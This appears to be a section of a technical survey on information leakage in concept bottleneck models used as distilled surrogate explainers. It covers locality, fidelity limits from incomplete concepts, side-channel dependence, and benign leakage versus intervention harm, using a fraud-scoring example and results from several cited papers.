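In one trial, the classes were the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, the concepts described their length, thickness and width, and the main tree had 15 leaves. With a sequentially trained concept network, three leaves gained splits. In one of them, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, and the estimated leakage was 0.23 bits. With a jointly trained network, six leaves gained splits, and the same leaf reached 80.7% accuracy with an estimated 0.97 bits of leakage. The sequential network never trained on the digit labels, so the difference of 0.74 bits estimates the joint network's excess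 leakage at that leaf. The researchers used true labels, but the comparison would work equally well with a teacher's decisions as the labels.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a sum of shallow trees to reproduce a teacher's scores. The teacher is the output layer of an existing concept bottleneck model (CBM), which computes its scores from soft concept predictions. The student receives the same predictions after rounding, and each of its trees combines at most three concepts. The concept predictor does not change.

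| Task | Measure | Teacher | Shallow trees | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | accuracy (%) | 79.8 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds | accuracy (%) | 51.8 | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| News topics | accuracy (%) | 89.6 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Restaurant ratings | R² | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.877 |

XGBoost also learned from the rounded concepts but can build much larger models. It did no better on the birds, so the loss of 3.9 points probably comes mostly from rounding rather than from the simplicity of the trees. The detail lost to rounding may have included both leakage and legitimate confidence. The table compares each model with the true labels, so it does not measure the student's fidelity to its teacher.

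The rounded students gained more accuracy from corrections. Shen and colleagues let a simulated expert correct one group of up to three related concepts at a time. The trees became more accurate than the linear teacher after three corrections on the ordinary bird photographs and after one on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. On the photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, the trees needed seven corrections to reach the accuracy that the teacher reached with 30.

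This teacher is a much easier case than a fraud classifier because it receives only concept predictions. Its scores cannot depend on input details missing from those predictions, whereas a black-box teacher's scores can. Trees on six rounded fraud concepts could produce at most 64 different scores, and any mismatch with the teacher's scores would appear as lower fidelity instead of hidden information in the concepts.

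### Predictions that depend on the right part of the input

A prediction for "suspicious device" should depend on data about the device, not on the size of the order. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call this property locality. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines whether the concept is present. For a bird's beak colour, the local region is the pixels that show the beak.

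They test locality in three ways:

- They search for the change outside the local region that alters the concept prediction most.
- They compare real examples with the same true concept value and record the largest difference between their predictions.
- They cover the region of an unrelated concept and check whether the prediction changes. It should change only if they cover the concept's own region.

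Many of the models the researchers tested failed, even on simple synthetic pictures that offered no shortcut to exploit. The researchers say this is because concept predictors cannot always tell different concepts apart. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that existing CBMs often fail to match concepts to the right image regions, and proposes a model trained to do so.

Raman and colleagues stress that locality and leakage are separate. For example, the four-score student's predictions for devices with the same true concept value differ by only 0.1, yet the student leaks the teacher's entire decision. Conversely, a prediction that depends on an irrelevant part of the background violates locality but leaks nothing if the teacher ignores that part.

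Still, enforcing locality would prevent some leakage. In the previous section, a student learned from faulty labels to predict a suspicious device for every large order. If its device prediction could depend only on device data, the student could not learn this unless that data also indicated the size of the order. None of the other methods in this section protects against such labels. But locality cannot prevent leakage through the device data, which the teacher also uses.

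*Advancing Model Explainability* (2025), published in the journal *Applied Sciences*, describes a distillation method, VICO-KD, that is meant to preserve locality. The teacher is a CBM, and the student is a smaller CBM with the same structure. For the bird and animal photographs, for instance, the student's image network has half as many channels in each of its main blocks. Besides matching the teacher's scores, the student has to match its saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that raise the score for a class. With M for a saliency map, the additional loss is the average over all classes and channels of

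‖M(teacher) − M(student)‖²

The paper reports improvements over ordinary distillation of 10.65% on birds, 2.9% on animals and 0.3% on celebrity faces. It also reports that the student outperforms its teacher when a person corrects concepts.

However, the saliency maps are for classes, not concepts. A match shows that the student and the teacher use the same parts of the image to recognise a species, but not that the prediction for "red wing" depends on the wing. If the teacher recognises a seabird partly by the water, VICO-KD's loss encourages the student to do the same.

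The method also adds a way for information to leak. In its joint version, the student learns from both the teacher's class scores and the teacher's concept scores. If the teacher's training pushed class information into its concept scores, the student is trained on concept labels that contain that information. The paper evaluates its models by their class and concept errors, neither of which would reveal this leakage.

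### Which method closes which route

The table shows how each method affects the four routes from the previous sections. It also includes gradient blocking, two-stage training, the independence loss and non-linear encoders. A route is "closed" if the method prevents it, "narrowed" if the method limits it, and "widened" if the method makes it worse. The entries are inferred from how each method works, because nobody appears to have measured teacher leakage for any of them. "Score as input" refers to output weights that depend on the teacher's score, as in DiConStruct's local variant, so only a method that replaces the output layer closes that route.

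| Method | Distillation gradient | Score as input | Fixed concept layer | Informed labels | Tested with a teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked gradient or two-stage training | closed | open | open | open | yes |
| Independence loss | narrowed | open | open | open | yes |
| Non-linear concept encoder | open | open | narrowed | open | yes |
| Rounded concepts, including autoregressive | closed | open | narrowed | open | only with shallow trees |
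| Rounded votes from dropout | closed | open | narrowed | open | no |
| Information-bottleneck penalty | narrowed | open | narrowed | open | no |
| Fixed concept lists for each class | widened | closed | narrowed | widened | no |
| Main tree with visible leaky splits | open | closed | open, but visible | open | no |
| Shallow trees on rounded concepts | closed | closed | narrowed | open | yes, with a CBM's output layer as teacher |
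| VICO-KD | open | open | open | widened if the teacher leaks | yes, with a CBM as teacher |
| Enforced locality | narrowed | open | narrowed | narrowed | none known |

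## Incomplete concepts, the limit on fidelity, and whether some leakage is acceptable

A student that leaked nothing would often match its teacher poorly, because the teacher uses all the data in a payment and a short list of concepts rarely covers everything that affects the teacher's score. Concepts are complete for a teacher if they determine its score. If they are incomplete, a student that uses only the true concepts cannot exceed a certain fidelity.

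### The highest fidelity that true concepts allow

Suppose two payments are equally common and have the same true value for every concept, but the teacher scores one at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. A student that uses only the true concept values must give both the same score. If that score is between 0.5 and 0.9, the two errors add up to 0.4, so the mean error is 0.2. Any other score gives a larger mean error. Fidelity on these payments therefore can't exceed 0.80, whatever the student's design or training.

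For a whole data set, the best single score for each combination of concepts is the median of the teacher's scores for the payments with that combination:

Highest fidelity = 1 − E|T − median(T | C)|

Even perfect training may not reach this limit, because the usual distillation loss is lowest at the mean of the teacher's scores, not the median. Suppose the teacher gives a score of 0.1 to 90% of the payments with the same concepts and 0.9 to the other 10%. A student that always predicts the median, 0.1, has a fidelity of 0.92. Cross-entropy instead leads the student to predict the mean, 0.18, which gives a fidelity of about 0.86.

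A student with fidelity above the limit must have information from outside the true concepts. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, a student can reach a fidelity of 1 by predicting 0.9 for "suspicious device" on one payment and 0.8 on the other. A weight of 22 on that prediction and a constant of −17.6 then give the teacher's scores, and concept accuracy stays the same. Fidelity and clean concept predictions therefore conflict once a student has reached the limit.

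The extra information doesn't have to come from distillation, since even a concept-only model's soft predictions contain some. A student whose fidelity is below the limit may still leak, for example if it predicts some concepts badly and uses leaked information to recover part of the lost fidelity.

In DiConStruct, Moreira and colleagues treat completeness as a condition for a valid explanation. They adapt an earlier completeness score, which compares a model that uses only the concepts with one that uses the full input. In distillation, a model with the full input can always match the teacher perfectly, so completeness reduces to how well a model can predict the teacher's score from the concepts.

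The result depends on whether that model receives true concept labels or the student's predictions. Moreira and colleagues describe its input as concept scores. If these scores are the student's own soft predictions, leakage makes the concepts look complete, as it would for the student that predicts 0.9 and 0.8. Measuring the limit requires many true concept labels. Six yes-or-no concepts have 64 combinations, so the 506 fraud payments that analysts labelled for testing would provide an average of only about eight per combination. Nobody appears to have published the limit for the fraud concepts, so it is unknown whether ConceptDistil or DiConStruct exceeds it.

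### A remainder for what the concepts miss

Instead of letting missing information leak into the concept predictions, a developer can give it a place of its own. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, did this for image classifiers in two steps:

1. They fit a linear model that predicts the teacher's chosen class from true concept labels. A penalty keeps the number of concepts small.
2. They freeze that model and add a second linear model, which uses the teacher's internal features to predict what the concepts could not. It may use only a few directions in the space of features.

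If both models were trained together, the second could copy the teacher's last layer without using the concepts. ELUDE imitates the teacher's predicted class, not its score. Information cannot leak into the concepts because the explanation uses labelled concepts instead of predicted ones.

The table shows the percentage of the teacher's choices that each explanation reproduced on new images. The column for all features shows the percentage a linear model could reproduce using every internal feature of the teacher.

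| Teacher | Concepts only | Concepts and eight directions | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor scenes | 95.7 | – | 97.7 |
| 16 types of scene | 46.2 | over 75 | 78.0 |
| 200 bird species (a joint CBM) | 29.4 | over 80 | – |

Both scene classifiers had the same 112 candidate concepts. Six of these, including sky, floor and tree, are almost enough to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, but the full list is far from enough to distinguish 16 scene types. Completeness therefore depends on the teacher's task as well as on the concepts.

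The bird result is surprising because that teacher is itself a concept bottleneck model, which predicts 112 bird attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that its soft predictions carry information that the true attributes lack. But 29.4% probably understates what the true attributes can explain, because the linear model was trained on only about 3,500 images of 200 species. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, each species has a unique attribute profile in the data that Koh and colleagues prepared, so those labels are complete, meaning that they are enough to identify the species.

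ELUDE can also overstate how much the teacher relies on the concepts. It uses the concepts to explain the teacher before considering anything else, so they account for whatever correlates with them. For example, a teacher that recognised outdoor scenes by their lighting might appear to rely on the sky.

The method is hard to use on live payments because it needs true concept labels for every input it explains, and an analyst doesn't know whether a device is suspicious until she has checked it. A surrogate would have to predict the concepts, and those predictions could leak.

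### How far a model relies on its side channel

Many concept models also use a neural network to compute a remainder from the input, which they pass to the output layer along with the predicted concepts. Researchers call this path a side channel. It deliberately bypasses the concepts and can make a model as accurate as an ordinary network, but the model may then hardly use its concepts.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this by running each model in two modes. In default mode, the side channel works normally, while in bottleneck mode it carries a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same class.

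Their definition also covers models in which the side channel sets weights or selects a rule, so it applies to ConceptDistil's attention network. In the earlier example, two payments had the same concept predictions (0.1, 0.3 and 0.9) but scored 0.70 and 0.20 because their attention weights differed. With the average of the two sets of weights (0.375, 0.25 and 0.375), both payments score 0.45. At a cut-off of 0.5, this changes one of the two decisions, so SIS is 50%. For a student that has to match a score, the average change in the score, here 0.25, would be more informative.

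Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on celebrity photographs and on the addition of two handwritten digits, using true labels and no teacher. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even on the addition task, where the concepts are the digits themselves and therefore determine the answer.

Adding a penalty for differences between the two modes raised SIS, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. One linear model that classified celebrities as young or not was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved the model's largest weights, many of which had been on unnamed numbers from the side channel, to concepts such as grey hair.

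On the addition task, linear models were either accurate but entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A linear layer cannot learn the task from the digits, so the side channel has to supply the missing combinations. Adding concepts would not remove this kind of dependence, but a more flexible output layer could.

SIS is easy to estimate, but Debot and Marra understate the uncertainty of the estimate. For a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 examples, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%. The inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%, and it would require roughly 4,600 examples to give an interval as narrow as theirs.

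Other measures can miss dependence on a side channel. Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score that compares the information in the concepts with the information in the concepts and the input together. Debot and Marra point out that this score can be 1 for a model whose output layer ignores the concepts, if the side channel only repeats information the concepts already contain. A strong response to interventions does not prove independence from the side channel, because a model can rely heavily on both its concepts and its side channel.

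SIS in turn does not detect leakage. The four-score student has no side channel, so its SIS is 100% even though its device prediction reveals the teacher's whole decision. Debot and Marra avoided this problem by rounding the concept predictions and stopping the task gradient from reaching them.

Incomplete concepts force a trade-off between SIS and agreement with the teacher. Let L be the largest share of the teacher's decisions that any model can match from the true concepts, and A the share that the student matches. If the concept predictions carry no extra information about the teacher, then

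SIS ≤ 1 + L − A

If a student's decision matches the teacher's and stays the same in bottleneck mode, the concepts alone can match the teacher on that decision. So if the concepts can match the teacher on only 80% of decisions and the student matches it on 95%, at least 15% of the student's decisions must depend on the side channel, and its SIS is at most 85%.

### The argument that leakage can be benign

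Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The argument of the June 2026 paper, which includes side channels under leakage, runs as follows:

1. Concept sets are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, and developers cannot foresee every concept a task will need. Automatically generated concepts don't solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.
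2. A model limited to incomplete concepts loses accuracy, which users are unlikely to accept. To be accurate, it needs other information from the input.
3. The evidence that leakage does harm is often inconclusive. Several leaky models respond to interventions at least as well as models with very little leakage. Critics who call leaky models uninterpretable seldom say how they would measure interpretability.
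4. Leakage can be benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that an intervention changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, which are accidental correlations that fail on new data, but sets this concern aside because any neural network can learn shortcuts.

The formal definition of benign leakage divides the representation of each concept into two parts. An intervention replaces C̄ᵢ, the part that stands for the concept, and leaves the residual Rᵢ alone. With R for all the residuals together, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

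- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain all the information about the label that the input has beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Whatever a concept adds to the others as evidence about the label is in the part that an intervention replaces. The subscript −i means all concepts except i.

Most of the leakage described in the earlier sections could not meet this definition. When a student stores each concept as one number and has no side channel, an intervention overwrites the whole number, including anything that leaked into it. No residual remains, so sufficiency can hold only if the concepts themselves are complete.

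To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, L_int, which is the output loss after every concept has its true value. With a flexible enough output layer, the lowest value it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by putting more information about the label into the residuals. No separate loss term enforces localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to develop because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. The experiments offer some support for this hypothesis. When an ordinary network was trained with L_int and no concept loss, the neurons chosen for interventions predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%.

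The main experiment used bird photographs, only 22 of the 112 concepts, and true labels throughout. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM, whose output layer receives the 22 concept predictions and 500 unnamed numbers. With L_int, it was 73.31% accurate, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained CBM, and it also responded better to interventions. Its concept AUC was almost the same, at 93.65% against 93.90%.

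Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest output weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent CBMs differing only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent CBM. The paper concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the clean one.

The overlap supports a weaker conclusion, because the unnamed numbers must matter a great deal. The hybrid model is almost 26 points more accurate than the CBM, which does not use them. Their influence can be spread over hundreds of small weights, none of them in the top five, and a number that varies widely can have a large effect through a small weight. SIS would measure how many predictions depend on the unnamed numbers, but the paper does not report it.

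The experiment is also better evidence for side channels than for leakage into the concept predictions, since the hybrid model keeps most of the extra information outside those predictions. By contrast, in a test on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, joint CBMs with one number per concept and L_int were more accurate than independent CBMs at first, but they lost accuracy as interventions overwrote the leaked information.

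### Interventions that make the prediction worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, satisfy localisation exactly, and still become worse when someone corrects its concepts. They call this increase in average loss "intervention harm".

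Their construction uses a true label, but it also works with a teacher's score. Suppose half of all payments involve a suspicious device (C) and, independently, half involve a second factor (U) that no concept covers. The teacher's score is 0.1 + 0.1·C + 0.7·U. The student predicts C as 0 or 1 and is wrong in a small share p of payments. Its side channel carries one number, Z, which is 1 if the predicted C differs from U and 0 if they match.

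The output layer can recover the hidden factor by comparing Z with the device prediction. If they differ, the factor is present. The table shows a payment with a suspicious device and no hidden factor, which the teacher scores at 0.2.

| Device prediction | Z | Student's score | Score after setting the device to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the analyst corrects a real mistake, and the student's error grows from 0.1 to 0.7. Z still reflects the old device prediction, so comparing it with the new value gives the wrong answer about the hidden factor.

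Localisation holds exactly here. Sufficiency falls short by the entropy of the device errors, which is 0.08 bits if 1% of predictions are wrong. In the published version, the label is C + bU, where b can be any number above 1, so the squared error after a correction can be arbitrarily large even if mistakes are very rare.

The harm is limited because the score lies between 0 and 1. In the fraud version, correcting every device raises the average absolute error from 0.1p to 0.7p, a tiny increase when p is small. But an analyst intervenes because a prediction is wrong, so the harm falls on exactly the payments she corrects.

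L_int does not cover the usual case in which someone corrects only a few concepts. To address it, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct, S, and one further concept, i. The loss for each example is

max(0, output loss after correcting S and i − output loss after correcting S)

This loss term is 0 unless the extra correction makes the prediction worse. The researchers block its gradient at the concept predictions, so it can change only the side channel and the output layer.

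They tested this on bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they trained three hybrid CBMs and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Harm is the rise in log loss, averaged over the test images. The values missing from the table appear only in the paper's plots.

| Measure | Neither loss | L_int | L_int and monotonic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after correcting all 50 concepts | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
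| Largest harm after correcting some of them | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful stage (%) | – | 91.2 | 51.4 |
| Task accuracy (%) | 77.94 | 78.21 | 78.11 |
| Squared error of concept predictions | 0.1410 | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

With L_int, correcting every concept was safe on average, but in nearly every order of correction, the model was at some point worse than before any correction. The monotonic loss greatly reduced this harm and hardly changed accuracy. Harm also tended to be greater for concept sets that left more of the species unexplained.

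The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted any rise in average loss above 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 means that, on a typical image, the probability the model gives the correct species falls by about half a percent of its value. But an average rise this small can still include large rises on individual images, as in the proof.

L_int also increased the squared error of the concept predictions by about 10%, and adding the monotonic loss removed roughly two thirds of that increase. The error matters to anyone who reads the predictions as an explanation. Verghese and colleagues add that people do not choose concepts at random, so the harm in real use may differ.

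### What carries over to a surrogate explainer

Nobody appears to have applied either side's argument to a surrogate explainer, so the points below are inferences from how surrogates work, not published findings.

The strongest argument for accepting leakage is that a model without it is less accurate. This argument applies to a student that replaces the teacher, but not to a surrogate, which makes no decisions. A surrogate with incomplete concepts matches the teacher less closely and gives the analyst an incomplete explanation. Leakage into the concept predictions improves the match but makes the explanation misleading.

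An intervention also means something different in a surrogate. In the bird experiments, correcting a concept should bring the prediction closer to the true species. When an analyst finds that the device in a payment is harmless and corrects that concept, the student's score changes, but the teacher's score remains at 0.80 because the payment data haven't changed.

If L_int or the monotonic loss used the teacher's score as its target, training would reward the student for staying at 0.80 after the correction. The side channel would have to carry whatever had raised the teacher's score, and correcting the device might have almost no effect. The student could have no intervention harm and still not show whether the teacher would have approved the payment if the device had been harmless.

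Moreira and colleagues describe DiConStruct's attributions as answers to that kind of question, but they compute them entirely within the student. A direct answer requires a new score from the teacher, which a developer could get by replacing the payment's device data with data from a harmless device and running the teacher again. In the first section's example, the student's score fell to 0.20 when the analyst set the device prediction to 0. The explanation is right about the device if the teacher's score for the altered payment also falls to about 0.20, and wrong if it stays near 0.80, however little intervention harm the student has. The altered payment must be realistic, so other fields that depend on the device may also have to change. Comparable changes to photographs are harder to make.

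A surrogate can account for what the concepts miss without a trained side channel. Because the teacher's score is already available, the surrogate can subtract its own score from it and show the difference as a separate item. For the two payments with identical concepts and teacher scores of 0.9 and 0.5, a surrogate limited to the concepts would give both 0.7. The explanation would then add 0.2 from outside the concepts for the first payment and subtract 0.2 for the second. The totals match the teacher's scores exactly, and the teacher's score does not change the concept predictions or their weights.

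This is compatible with Espinosa Zarlenga's point that partial explanations are useful, because the analyst can see how much is missing. A small difference still does not prove that the teacher uses the concepts, since they may only correlate with what it uses.

Large differences between the teacher's scores and what the concepts predict can help developers find missing concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated each direction of ELUDE's remainder, and one direction seemed to respond to castle-like buildings. They suggest labelling such patterns and adding them to the concept list. For a fraud teacher, analysts could start with the payments where the difference is largest.
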